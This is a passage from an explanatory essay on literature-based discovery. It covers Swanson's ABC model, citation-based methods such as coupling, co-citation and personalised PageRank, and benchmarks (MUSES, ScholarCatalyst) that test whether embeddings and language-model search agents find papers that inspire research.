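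Here a is the number of magnesium papers with the term in their titles, c is the same count for migraine papers, and h is the number of different headings the two groups share. A term in two magnesium titles and three migraine titles, with four shared headings, has a weight of 400/6, or about 67. A term in 50 magnesium titles and 40 migraine titles, with 15 shared headings, has a weight of only 0.75.

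Keeping only terms with a weight of at least 1 cut the list from 1,410 terms to 466, including 35 of the 43 useful ones. Those 35 still covered all eleven arguments. A reader would go through about 13 terms for each useful one. Swanson and colleagues call the result suggestive because they tested the formula on this one case, where they already knew which terms were useful.

They also found that a long list of shared terms isn't a sign that two subjects are related. They assembled sets of papers whose titles contained neutral words such as "balance" and "including". Pairs of these sets shared about three times as many terms as the magnesium and migraine sets, which were the same size. A random set covers many subjects, so it has a larger vocabulary and more chances to overlap with another set.

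Later systems have other filters. Some map words to a standard medical vocabulary. This merges synonyms and separates different meanings of the same word, and would probably have removed the cheetahs. Others accept only certain kinds of pairs, such as a drug and a disease, or require a sentence that states a relation, such as "treats", instead of counting words that appear together. The output can still be enormous. Preiss (2025), in *A Hybrid Approach to Literature-Based Discovery*, cites a search that found 2,740,314 paths between 35 compounds from one group of plants and three types of diabetes.

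### Testing by rediscovery and by time-slicing

Researchers usually test a new method by giving it only the papers published before one of Swanson's discoveries and checking whether it makes the same discovery. A method can easily pass this test by accident or with help. *Emerging approaches in literature-based discovery* (Sebastian, Siew and Orimaye, 2017) describes a replication of the migraine case in which the researchers removed several highly ranked linking terms because they knew these wouldn't lead to magnesium. Another method did better at finding fish oil when its designers steered it through terms such as "platelet". A scientist with a new problem can't give a method this kind of help because she doesn't know the answer.

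There are also very few cases to test on. Preiss notes that studies often use only the first two, fish oil and magnesium. A designer who keeps adjusting a method until it finds those two may end up with one that finds nothing else. Success can also mean very little, because a method counts as having rediscovered the right pair even if that pair is just somewhere in a list of 80,000.

Time-slicing allows much larger tests. The researcher picks a date, runs the method on papers published before it, and counts how many of the proposed links appear in papers published afterwards. If a method run on papers published up to 2015 proposes 1,000 new uses for drugs, and 50 of them appear in print by 2025, its precision is 5%.

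That figure may understate the method's accuracy, because some of the other 950 proposals may be correct but untested. It can also overstate the method's value. If a drug treats one kind of arthritis, somebody will soon try it on another, so a method that proposes only obvious extensions of current work will score well. A link between two fields whose researchers ignore each other's work could go untested for decades, and it counts as a mistake until someone tests it. Time-slicing therefore tends to reward predicting what researchers were about to do anyway, which is almost the opposite of what Swanson wanted.

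Both tests have a further problem when used on language models. If a model was trained on recent text, that text probably includes material on fish oil and Raynaud's, and it may include papers published after a time-slicing date. Restricting the model's search to old papers doesn't remove what it learned in training.

### The dispute over how much the method has found

Smalheiser helped to develop the ABC model and later criticized it. In a 2012 review he argued that the model is only one of several that the field could use, though it isn't wrong. He thought the field most urgently needed objective measures of how interesting a scientist would find a proposed link. Counting linking terms doesn't measure this, since a trivial link can have dozens of them. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues likewise describe undiscovered public knowledge as a variety of situations,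 including some that nobody has yet tackled with machine learning.

One of Swanson's projects falls outside the usual pattern. He and his colleagues searched for viruses that might serve as biological weapons by listing those that some papers had studied for virulence and others for stability. They wanted the viruses themselves, the Bs, rather than a new link between virulence and stability.

Sebastian and colleagues list nine associations that literature-based discovery has found, along with suggested treatments for several diseases and new uses for existing drugs. The only clinical trial they mention in that list is the fish-oil trial. Preiss found few well-documented discoveries suitable for testing a new system, and used four.

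Even Swanson's own list depends on what counts as a discovery. In 1996 he and Smalheiser presented seven cases as noninteractive literatures, but their descriptions show that two don't qualify. Researchers had already connected indomethacin and oestrogen with Alzheimer's disease, so the new ideas were a possible harm from indomethacin and a possible mechanism for oestrogen. Swanson and colleagues acknowledge that a few papers had also connected magnesium with migraine before 1988.

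This is a small result for four decades of work, but the reason may be that few people used the tools, more than any weakness in the idea. *EpiphaNet*, which describes one such tool, reports that Swanson's ideas had been popular with information scientists but had gained little acceptance among biomedical researchers, and that very few studies had looked at scientists using these systems. Testing even a good lead also requires someone with the money and patients to run a trial.

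### Language models as readers and filters

Kastrin and colleagues attribute the field's difficulties to three weaknesses of the classical systems. These systems were built for small collections, depend on controlled vocabularies that mostly exist in medicine, and need experts to intervene at nearly every stage. Newer systems often store findings as a knowledge graph, a network in which each connection is a statement such as "fish oil reduces blood viscosity", and train a model to predict which connections are missing. These systems handle large collections better, but a neural network that predicts a connection may provide no explanation for it, and a scientist deciding whether to run a trial needs one.

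In principle, a researcher could replace the whole procedure by asking a language model for a new hypothesis. Preiss decided against this because earlier studies had found that models mostly produced well-established information. She used a language model to read the papers and filter the results, but kept the old ABC step for proposing hypotheses.

Preiss gave the language model Command R+ ten example abstracts and asked it to extract statements such as "X treats Y" from others. The results were compared with those of SemRep, a standard tool that does the same job with hand-written rules. In one evaluation, SemRep found only about a third of the relations it should have, and 45% of those it extracted were wrong. Of the 1,472 papers about Raynaud's syndrome, Command R+ extracted usable relations from 519 and SemRep from 430. Fewer than 1% of the relations they extracted were identical, so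 the choice of extraction tool greatly affects which relations are available to the ABC step.

Both versions rediscovered all four of the known links that Preiss tested, but the language model's version produced fewer candidates each time.

| Known link | Candidates using SemRep | Candidates using the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Raynaud's syndrome and fish oil | 99 | 33 |
| Migraine and magnesium | 3,693 | 1,400 |
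| Alzheimer's disease and indomethacin | 151,241 | 85,412 |
| Myasthenia gravis and thalidomide | 3,829 | 3,590 |

The Alzheimer's result is only technically a rediscovery, because nobody will read 85,412 suggestions. A rheumatologist could read 33 in one sitting.

Preiss also ran a time-slicing test on papers from January and February 2023, checking the proposed treatments against papers published up to the end of 2024. Of the 207,123 candidates from SemRep's relations, 0.32% appeared in later papers, compared with 0.45% of the 124,086 from the language model's relations. The language model's list was more precise, but SemRep's contained more confirmed links, roughly 660 against 560. Both percentages would probably rise with a longer wait, because two years is a short time for a new treatment to reach print.

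To filter the candidates, Preiss asked language models whether each proposed treatment was already known. In a random sample of 1,000 candidates, the answer was yes for 28% of those based on SemRep and 19% of those based on the language model. Removing these would save an expert some time. But when Preiss used the same kind of question on 50 pairs of drugs and conditions from clinical trials that started in or after May 2024, Command R+ classified 70% as known. Preiss checked ten of these answers and in nine cases found an already published link between the treatments the trial was comparing. The model therefore had some basis for its answers, but a filter this strict could remove ideas that doctors consider worth testing on patients.

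It's less clear that Preiss was right to keep models from proposing ideas. One of the studies behind that decision introduced SciMON, a system that takes a research context in ordinary language and writes a complete idea instead of naming two linked terms. It compares each idea with published work and revises it until it is different enough. Preiss cites the study as evidence that models' ideas lack novelty and technical depth, while Kastrin and colleagues cite it as progress because SciMON's ideas were more original and had more depth than GPT-4's. Both can be right, since SciMON's ideas could be better than GPT-4's and still not be very good. The models in these studies also date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what a current model could propose.

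### Finding a result that already exists

GPT-5 found papers in which mathematicians had already solved ten problems posed by Paul Erdős that were listed as open on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that the model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution.

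The announcement confused finding known results with producing new ones. GPT-5 did the first, which was useful because an expert on these problems had missed the results. A mathematician may solve a problem without knowing that Erdős posed it, and readers of the paper then have no reason to connect the two. But each answer GPT-5 found was already complete, and anyone who doubted it could read the proof. Swanson's fish-oil paper proposed a new hypothesis. He found both halves of the argument in print, but the conclusion was in neither, and testing it required giving fish oil to patients.

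The hospital researcher's search involves both an existing result and a new hypothesis. The traffic paper provides the result, but whether the same remedy would work in an emergency department is a new hypothesis, even if the traffic engineers' evidence is excellent. An assistant that summarised the paper as a solution to her problem would make the same mistake as the OpenAI announcement. The ABC model could lead her to the paper only if a term such as "queue" connected the two fields. If the engineers had used different words throughout, she would need a method that doesn't depend on linking terms.

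## Citation links as a guide to related ideas

A citation connects two papers even if they have no words in common. Garfield (1955), in *Citation Indexes for Science*, proposed an index that would list, under each paper, every later paper that cites it. American lawyers had used a similar index for court cases since 1873. Garfield called his version an "association-of-ideas index" because it would bring together papers that a subject index keeps apart.

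Garfield had wanted a citation index for his own research. The Radio Corporation of America had built a reading aid for blind people that turned each printed letter into a distinct sound. Garfield was working on a machine for copying print and wondered whether anyone had suggested using the reading aid for that. Anyone who had would probably have cited the article about it, perhaps in a paper unrelated to blindness. He found one unexpected citation by chance, in the last paragraph of an article on information theory. Subject indexers couldn't be expected to file that article under reading aids, since covering every paragraph of every paper would take "an army of indexers". Garfield argued that authors already do this work, because when they cite a paper they classify it from their own point of view, in up-to-date terms.

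As a trial, Garfield checked more than 500 articles in one journal for references to a 1946 paper by Hans Selye on how the body adapts to stress. He found 23, in articles on subjects that included gout, asthma and spinal cord injury. The standard medical index listed none of these articles under "Adaptation". Many of the references told the reader little, though, and several articles listed Selye's paper without mentioning it in the text. Garfield expected citations from more distant fields to be rarer, but thought they might be the most useful.

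Henry Small later argued that a frequently cited paper becomes a symbol for a concept. *Citation Data as Science Indicators*, by Garfield, Malin and Small, describes a test of this idea in chemistry that examined the words authors used when they cited well-known papers. The more citations a paper had, the more uniform the wording was, and some papers had become almost interchangeable with a phrase such as "Hammond's postulate". If citations work this way, two papers with the same references probably draw on the same ideas, even if their authors use different terms. But only about 1% of the works cited in a given year receive ten or more citations, so most papers never acquire such a clear meaning.

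### Coupling and co-citation

Reference lists can link papers in two ways. Kessler (1963) defined a unit of bibliographic coupling as one reference that two papers share. In a larger study, *Bibliographic coupling between scientific papers*, Kessler (1963) used a computer to group papers by this criterion and found that the papers in each group were logically related. Small (1973), in *Co‐citation in the scientific literature*, linked two papers if later papers cited both, and measured the strength of the link by the number of those later papers. Irina Marshakova published the same idea in a Russian journal that year.

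Both counts come from one table of citations, a matrix A with a row and a column for every paper. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if paper i cites paper j, and 0 otherwise. In this invented collection, the traffic paper cites only older traffic papers, which aren't in the table.

| Citing paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Triage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Nurse staffing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
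| 3. Emergency department crowding | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Ward discharge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Traffic on slip roads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To find how many references papers 3 and 4 share, multiply their rows entry by entry and add up the products. An entry contributes 1 only where both papers cite the same work, so the result is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0, or 2. Doing this for every pair of rows is the same as multiplying A by its transpose, Aᵀ, which is A with its rows and columns swapped:

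coupling of i and j = (A Aᵀ)ᵢⱼ = sum over k of Aᵢₖ × Aⱼₖ

Co-citation compares columns instead, because the column for a paper shows who cites it:

co-citation of i and j = (Aᵀ A)ᵢⱼ = sum over k of Aₖᵢ × Aₖⱼ

Papers 1 and 2 have identical columns with two 1s each, so their co-citation count is also 2. The diagonal of A Aᵀ gives the length of each paper's reference list, and the diagonal of Aᵀ A gives the number of citations each paper has received.

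Raw counts favour papers with long reference lists or many citations. *Citation Context Analysis* (Small and Greenlee, 1980) gives a common correction for co-citation, the Jaccard coefficient. It divides the number of papers citing both works by the number citing at least one. The same correction works for shared references.

| Pair | Shared references | Normalised | Papers citing both | Normalised |
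|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage and staffing | 0 | – | 2 | 2 / (2 + 2 − 2) = 1 |
| Triage and crowding | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 / (2 + 1 − 1) = 0.5 |
| Crowding and discharge | 2 | 2 / (2 + 3 − 2) = 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Crowding and traffic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction matters most for papers that describe widely used methods. *Mapping the Structure of Science*, a chapter of Garfield's book on citation indexing, recounts the first attempt by Small and Belver Griffith to map science by co-citation. They started with 1,832 works that had at least ten citations in the first quarter of 1972. Most of the clusters matched recognisable specialties, but one large cluster of biomedical papers stayed whole even when they required strong links. Of its 31 papers with the highest co-citation rates, 29 were about methods. When they removed every methods paper, 74 separate specialties appeared.

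Normalisation has a similar effect without deleting anything. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a laboratory method, 50 cite a paper on one disease, and 30 cite both. The normalised link is the 30 papers that cite both divided by the 1,020 that cite either, or about 0.03. Two papers on the disease with 50 citations each, 30 of them shared, would have a link of 30 / 70, or about 0.43. Normalisation makes the map of specialties tidier, but it weakens many of the links between specialties. Most of those links probably should be weakened, since two fields can use the same chemical test without having a problem in common.

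### When the links appear

A paper's reference list doesn't change after publication, so the coupling between two papers is fixed once both are published. An assistant can therefore use coupling on a paper that came out yesterday. Co-citation takes longer, because other people must first read both papers and publish something that cites both. Garfield and colleagues say it normally takes two or three years for scientists' citations to show that a work is important. *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) considers co-citation most suitable for older papers and notes that it leaves out recent ones that nobody has cited.

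Although co-citation links are delayed, they can reflect what researchers learn later. Suppose a sixth paper in the invented collection cites both the crowding paper and the traffic paper. Their co-citation count rises from 0 to 1, and the normalised link becomes 1 / (2 + 1 − 1), or 0.5. Their coupling stays at 0 permanently. But co-citation can help the hospital researcher find the connection only after somebody else has seen it and published it.

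If the two fields cite neither each other nor any of the same works, and no later paper cites both, there is nothing to count. Sorting the papers by field then turns A into two blocks, H for the hospital papers and T for the traffic papers, with zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by the transpose keeps the blocks apart:

A = [H 0; 0 T]

A Aᵀ = [H Hᵀ 0; 0 T Tᵀ]

Aᵀ A = [Hᵀ H 0; 0 Tᵀ T]

Every count of citation links between a hospital paper and a traffic paper is zero, however many papers each field has. Swanson's noninteractive literatures are close to this case, though coupling could still connect them through a shared source. For example, if hospital and traffic researchers both cite the same textbook on queues, their papers are coupled even though neither group knows the other's work.

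### Maps of science and maps for readers

Researchers have mostly judged these methods by how well they sort papers into subjects. Boyack and Klavans (2010), in *Co‐citation analysis, bibliographic coupling, and direct citation*, grouped 2,153,769 biomedical articles from 2004 to 2008 by each method. They tested whether the articles in a group used similar words and whether articles funded by the same grant ended up together. Coupling did slightly better than co-citation, and direct citation, where one paper cites the other, did much worse. A combination of coupling and shared words did best.

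Five years later, Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, reached the opposite conclusion about direct citation. This time they measured how strongly each method concentrated the references of articles with at least 100 references in a few groups. Direct citation beat both coupling and co-citation. The two results may not conflict, because direct citation can link two papers only if both are in the collection, and a collection covering only five years leaves out most of the older works its articles cite.

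Neither study tests what the hospital researcher needs. A method that grouped her crowding paper with the traffic paper would score lower on accuracy, because the two use different words, have different funders and would rarely appear in the same review. The encyclopedia entry on citation analysis by ISKO, a knowledge organisation society, notes that searching for a subject through citations assumes that citing and cited documents are normally related in subject. When that assumption holds, citations are largely another way to measure topic, though they handle differences in vocabulary better than BM25 does.

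Several tools offer these measures to readers. Connected Papers is a website that draws a map of papers related to one the user picks. Its makers say that its similarity measure is based on co-citation and bibliographic coupling, so two papers can appear next to each other on the map even if neither cites the other. For each map, the site compares tens of thousands of papers and shows the few dozen most strongly connected to the starting paper. The Science Citation Index has offered bibliographic coupling since 1988 as "Related Records", but *From Bibliographic Coupling to Co-Citation Analysis via Algorithmic Historio-Bibliography* (Garfield, 2001) reported that only about 1% of users had tried it.

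### Following longer chains

Coupling and co-citation link only papers that are two citations apart. Personalised PageRank can also score more distant papers. It is based on a hypothetical reader who starts at one of the researcher's own papers and repeatedly moves at random to a paper that the current one cites or that cites it. Before each step, the reader has a small chance, often 10%, of returning to the start. Each paper's score is the share of time the reader would spend there in the long run.

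Suppose the crowding paper cites a textbook on queues, and a review of traffic research cites both the textbook and the traffic paper. The traffic paper is then three links away from the crowding paper. The two papers share no references and no paper cites both, so coupling and co-citation are zero. A reader who follows links at random in either direction, with a 10% chance of returning to the crowding paper at each step, would spend about 26% of the time at the crowding paper, 35% at the textbook, 27% at the review and 12% at the traffic paper.

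A real textbook might have 10,000 citations, so the reader would have only about one chance in 10,000 of going from it to that particular review. Distant papers therefore get low scores even when a chain of citations leads to them. Another method, Adamic–Adar, only compares papers within two links of each other, but gives less weight to popular intermediaries. A shared neighbour with 10 links adds 1 / ln 10, or 0.43, to the score, while one with 10,000 links adds only 0.11. Both methods give a score of zero when no chain of citations connects the fields.

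### Training embeddings on citations

An embedding model can learn from citations and then score papers that have none. SPECTER, which Arman Cohan and colleagues released in 2020, is a neural network that reads a paper's title and abstract and produces an embedding. Its training data consists of triplets, each containing a paper, a work that it cites and a work that it doesn't. For each triplet, the network computes a penalty called the triplet loss:

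loss = max(0, distance to the cited work − distance to the uncited work + 1)

If the cited work is at distance 2 and the uncited work is at distance 2.4, the loss is 0.6. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which moves the cited work closer and the uncited one further away. Once the uncited work is at least 1 further away than the cited one, the loss is zero and that triplet no longer affects training.

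Most of the uncited works are random papers, usually on unrelated topics. The rest are harder to tell apart from the cited ones, because the cited paper cites them but the original paper doesn't. A related model, SciNCL, chooses its examples by how close papers are in the whole citation network, so a single missing citation doesn't count as proof that two papers are unrelated.

After training, the network needs only a paper's text, so it can place a new paper that nobody has cited. It may also learn that two different terms are related because papers using one often cite papers using the other. But a missing citation looks the same in the training data whether the author found the work useless or had never heard of it. If the traffic paper is used as the uncited example for a hospital paper, training moves their embeddings further apart, which is one reason such embeddings can fail to match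 related papers from different fields.

### Predicting the references of a researcher's next paper

Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026), in *MUSES*, built a test of how far citation links can reach beyond what a researcher already knows, using 1.04 million cases. Each case involves two consecutive papers that a researcher led as last author. A system has to predict the references of the second paper from only what the researcher had published before the first. It gets no question, title or abstract for the new project, and it ranks up to 2.33 million candidates that were already in print.

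Pandey and colleagues score each ranking on three sets of targets, because a system could do well by listing works the researcher always cites. The easiest set contains every eligible work the next paper cites. A stricter one leaves out anything the researcher had cited before. The strictest also leaves out anything cited by people who coauthored with the researcher in the previous five years, since one of them might have passed it on.

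They compared 24 configurations on about 135,000 test cases. One ranked papers by popularity, regardless of the researcher. The other 23 used the researcher's history through words, embeddings, citation links or models trained for the task. The citation methods used a network of 103 million papers and 1.31 billion links. The main measure, Hit@100, is the share of cases in which at least one target appears in the first 100 results.

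| Method | Any cited work, Hit@100 | New to researcher and recent coauthors, Hit@100 | Same targets, Hit@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 7.0% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Co-citation | 23.7% | 6.6% | 11.1% |
| Bibliographic coupling | 31.2% | 22.3% | 36.1% |
| Adamic–Adar | 37.9% | 25.9% | 41.6% |
| BM25 | 34.0% | 26.8% | 45.9% |
| SPECTER2 (embedding trained on citations) | 37.4% | 29.0% | 48.8% |
| Personalised PageRank | 46.3% | 31.1% | 54.1% |
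| GritLM-7B (general text embedding) | 41.7% | 34.0% | 56.8% |

Personalised PageRank leads by a clear margin on the easiest set, but on the strictest one it falls behind GritLM-7B, a text embedding that does not directly use citation links. Between the two sets, co-citation loses nearly three-quarters of its score, while coupling loses less than a third.

The scoring rules may explain this. A co-citation link needs a third paper that cites both the target and something by the researcher. Scientists often cite their own earlier papers, so the researcher may well have written that third paper. If so, the researcher has already cited the target, and the stricter sets exclude it. The strictest set also excludes the target if a recent coauthor wrote the third paper. Almost all remaining co-citation links must therefore come from outsiders who had cited the researcher's work before the cutoff.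 Many of the researchers had published only a handful of papers by then, so they may have had few such citations or none.

The figures for longer lists fit this explanation. Going from 100 results to 1,000 adds 23 percentage points for personalised PageRank on the strictest set but only 4.5 for co-citation. Co-citation lists only papers with a score above zero, so for many researchers it probably runs out of candidates.

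The exclusions affect coupling less because it uses the target's own references. If a target cites something that the researcher has also cited, the two are coupled even if nobody has cited the target. In a smaller set of 9,108 targets that the researchers' next papers appeared to build on, 1,148 had no recorded citations before the cutoff, so co-citation could not have found them. Of these, 76% appeared in the top 1,000 of at least one of the 24 rankings, compared with 64% of the targets that did have citations.

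Personalised PageRank loses a different advantage on the stricter sets. It gives high scores to works the researcher has already cited, because they are one link away from its starting point, and only the easiest set includes those works. The stricter sets also have fewer targets, which would lower any method's score. To measure this effect, Pandey and colleagues removed targets at random from the easiest set until it had as many as the stricter sets. On works new to the researcher, personalised PageRank still scored 7.8 points lower than the reduced number of targets would predict, compared with 2.1 to 3.0 points for BM25 and two embeddings. They didn't run this check on co-citation or coupling, so the explanation for co-citation's larger fall remains an inference from its formula.

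### How much a researcher's history can tell

A system with a good Hit@100 can still miss most of the targets. On works new to the researcher, SPECTER2 found at least one target in 32% of cases, but only 9% of a case's targets on average. Even the pooled top 100 results from all 24 configurations contained no targets in 36% of cases.

A researcher's own papers carry information about the individual. Pandey and colleagues replaced each researcher's papers with those of three others who worked in the same field, had published about as much and wrote about the most similar subjects. On a measure that gives more credit for higher ranks, the researcher's own papers scored 6.3 to 6.9 times as high as the substitutes. An assistant that recommended the same papers to everyone in a specialty would lose most of this advantage.

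Knowing something about the new project helps even more. When Pandey and colleagues added the next paper's title to the history, SPECTER2's Hit@100 on works new to the researcher rose from 32% to 54%, and adding the abstract raised it to 65%. BM25 rose from 30% to 40% with the title and to 77% with the abstract, where it beat both embeddings. This test is easier than searching at the start of a project, because an abstract written after the project is finished contains words the researcher may have learned from the works she is looking for. The hospital researcher, for example, might initially describe her problem without using the word "throughput".

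Pandey and colleagues also asked authors which works had most directly inspired their papers. They sent invitations about 12,681 papers, received replies for 2,295 and could use 1,633. Each invitation listed up to eight references from the paper, and authors could name other works. The best embedding placed at least one named work in its top 100 in 59% of these cases. When the researcher hadn't cited the named work before, the best result was 36%.

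The citation methods did worse on the authors' answers. Across all named works, personalised PageRank reached 34%, coupling 26% and co-citation 18%. Co-citation fell to 5% on works new to the researcher and recent coauthors. Some named works were missing from the citation network and counted as misses for these methods, so the gap partly reflects incomplete records. The authors who replied also may not be typical, as more than half of the usable cases came from the life sciences. The list of eight references may have influenced what people named.

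### What citation targets leave out

A reference list doesn't distinguish work that changed a project from work its authors cited out of politeness. Pandey and colleagues tried to do so by using a language model to find passages around citations that describe building on an earlier idea or method. Where the text was available, the model found such passages for only 7.6% of the works that authors said had inspired them, though this was about four times the rate for other works in the same papers. Two people read the citation passages for 40 of the inspiring works the model hadn't flagged and found no sign of such use either, so the model wasn't simply overlooking it. Authors apparently seldom explain in print how a work shaped their own, and some of the works they named were not in their reference lists.

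A work counted as "new to the researcher" may be one she read years ago without citing, or it may be on exactly the same topic as everything else she has read. MUSES doesn't measure how far each target is from the researcher's field, so the 34% on the strictest set could consist mostly of papers close to her own field. About 96% of the candidates are also works that some researcher's next paper in the data cited. A system searching the whole literature would have to deal with many more papers that nobody found useful.

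The most serious omission is work that would have helped the researcher but that she never found. If the hospital researcher's next paper cites nothing from traffic engineering, a system that ranked the slip-road paper first would get no credit for it, while one that found a staffing paper she would have read anyway would score a hit. The same gap affects any model trained on her references, because the slip-road paper can appear in the training data only as something she didn't cite.

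## Tests of whether search systems find the papers that inspire a project

In many newer assistants, a language model splits each question into parts, searches for each part and uses the results to choose the next searches. This could find papers that a search using the researcher's own words would miss, provided the model generates the right search terms.

Google launched Scholar Labs in November 2025. According to Google (2025), it identifies the topics, aspects and relationships in a question and searches Google Scholar for all of them. A Google spokesperson told infoDOCKET (2025) that it also explains how each paper answers the question, using the full text where available. Google gives few other details, but the librarian Tay tested it and guessed that it runs about ten versions of the question and then has a language model check the results one by one.

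Ai2 has published more about its Asta tools. According to the documentation for *Asta Paper Finder*, a language model turns the query into a structured description, a planner picks one of several workflows, and a language model judges the retrieved abstracts and passages. Ai2's launch announcement, reposted in *Tagged for OEG Connect*, adds that the tool runs follow-up queries based on what it finds. Ai2's Scholar QA, described in *Organized Literature Synthesis with Attribution* (2025), works more like OpenScholar. Scholar QA searches abstracts by keyword and open-access papers by passage, reranks the passages and writes a report in several steps.

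Deep research agents repeatedly search, read and check what is still missing. But in all these designs, the language model can evaluate only what a search engine returns.

### Asking authors which papers helped

Researchers know things about the origins of their papers that the reference lists leave out. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) used this knowledge to test search systems. The team recruited 184 researchers who had led 207 recent computer science projects and asked them which earlier papers had helped or could have helped, including papers they hadn't seen at the time.

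Each project has one core question about its central problem and several subfield questions, each approaching that problem from a particular line of research, for a total of 894 questions. Each question is a short paragraph describing what was known and unresolved when the project began, without the eventual solution. A system must find the helpful papers in a collection of about 191,000, using only those published before the project's own paper.

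One project studied classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes image generators follow their instructions more closely. Its core question was whether a simplified model could explain why the technique works. The author credited a 2018 paper on contrastive principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns that are stronger in one dataset than in another. The question doesn't mention comparing datasets. The author had worked out that the guidance depended on the difference between two covariance matrices, and found the paper by searching for work on such differences. In the test, a system must find the same paper without being told about the covariance matrices.

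To save authors time, Gemini 3.1 Pro read each finished paper and drafted the questions and a list of cited papers that might have helped. BM25 and an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, then searched for uncited papers, and another language model shortened the list. The authors revised the questions, labelled each candidate as helpful or not, and explained their choices. They could also add papers. On average, they judged 3.2 papers helpful and rejected 10.0 for each core question, compared with 6.1 and 6.9 for each subfield question.

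### Search agents against a single search

Kim and colleagues tested three kinds of agent. The tool-calling agent searches for the question as written, runs up to five more rounds of searches and scores each paper it finds. The deep research agent splits the question into up to six parts and makes up to 20 searches. Both retrieve papers with the embedding model Gemini Embedding 2. The text-search agent instead looks for exact words and patterns in titles and abstracts.

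| System | Recall@20, core questions | Recall@20, subfield questions |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTER2 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| BM25 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Text-search agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Tool-calling agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Deep research agent, o3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Text-search agent, Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Tool-calling agent, Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
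| Deep research agent, Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Over all 894 questions, the best retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, has a Recall@20 of 0.48, and the best agent on an older model has 0.42. Kim and colleagues conclude that agentic search, in which a language model plans and repeats the searches, does no better than embedding retrieval. It is fairer to compare the agents with Gemini Embedding 2, the retriever they use, which scores about 0.44 alone. Qwen3-Embedding-8B also had an advantage because it helped choose the papers that authors judged. It leads Gemini Embedding 2 only on the subfield questions, where far more of the credited papers were uncited, the kind it had helped to find. Even so, GPT-4.1 gained nothing by making about six searches per question instead of one.

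Kim and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 and o3, which are old models, because their training data ends in June 2024, before any of the 207 papers appeared. Claude Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026 and may include most of the finished papers, but the best agent using that model reaches only 0.51 overall.

Memory of its training data may account for some of Fable's lead, but there is little direct evidence of this. Kim and colleagues tested for such an effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training data ends in February 2026, by comparing 23 projects published before that date with 23 published after it. On core questions, the Sol agent beat the retriever by 0.07 on the earlier projects and 0.06 on the later ones. If memory had helped much, the margin on the earlier projects should have been larger than the other by more than this, though 23 projects per group is a small sample.

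The text-search agents had no embeddings, but Fable scored 0.52 on core questions, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4.1. Fable must have supplied the right search terms itself, whether from memory of these papers or from broad knowledge of computer science. A model that knows the literature well enough can apparently overcome the limits of a similarity measure. On subfield questions, Fable did no better than a single search with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and it cost more than a dollar per question.

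### Similarity doesn't separate helpful papers from related ones

Kim and colleagues' main finding is that the papers that authors rejected were at least as similar to the question as the helpful ones, whether measured by shared words or closeness of embeddings. A system that ranks by similarity therefore has no good way to put the helpful papers first.

The way the candidates were chosen partly explains this result. For subfield questions, authors accepted 85.1% of the candidates their papers had cited but only 35.1% of the uncited ones, so most of the rejected papers were candidates because a search had ranked them as similar. Similarity is still very useful for narrowing down the collection, though it doesn't show which of the remaining papers will help. The best retriever's top 20 includes nearly half of the helpful papers, while 20 papers picked at random would include about one in 10,000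 of them.

Citations miss many of these papers too. Authors had never cited 43.6% of the papers they credited for subfield questions, compared with 4.5% for core questions. Of the uncited papers for subfield questions, 67.8% shared no references with the project's paper, so bibliographic coupling would give them a score of zero. Many of the uncited papers may be ones that could have helped but didn't.

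Nearly half of the credited papers (49.5%) came from outside the project's subject area. Almost the whole collection is computer science, though, which makes this figure less encouraging for cross-field search. Vision and robotics researchers share most of their methods and much of their vocabulary, so a vision project that draws on a robotics paper crosses a much smaller gap than a hospital researcher who draws on traffic engineering.

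### Failing to retrieve and failing to recognise

An agent can miss a helpful paper because its searches don't return it or because the language model leaves it out of the final list. GPT-4.1's tool-calling agent found 46% of the helpful papers and put 41% of them in its final top 20. It therefore missed far more papers in searching than in choosing the final list. Its follow-up searches added little. Across the agents, the first search, which used the question as written, returned about two-thirds of all the helpful papers they found.

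Agents also sometimes failed to recognize helpful papers that their searches had found. In one case, the o3 agent's first search ranked helpful papers first and fifth, but the agent left both out of its final list.

To test separately whether language models recognize helpful papers, Kim and colleagues gave the models the retriever's top 20 papers for each of 100 questions and asked them to rerank each list. They then swapped any missing helpful papers in for unhelpful ones and had the models rerank the lists again.

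| Reranker | Core Recall@5, original list | Core Recall@5, missing papers added | Subfield Recall@5, original list | Subfield Recall@5, missing papers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Fable gains much more than GPT-4.1 from the added papers, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that poor retrieval holds back the stronger rerankers. But the rerankers also have serious trouble recognizing helpful papers. Randomly ordering a list of 20 that contains every helpful paper would give an average Recall@5 of 0.25, and GPT-4.1 scores 0.26 on the subfield questions. Even Fable leaves 40% of the helpful papers for core questions outside its top five. These scores may somewhat understate performance, because the lists could include helpful papers that nobody asked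 the author to judge.

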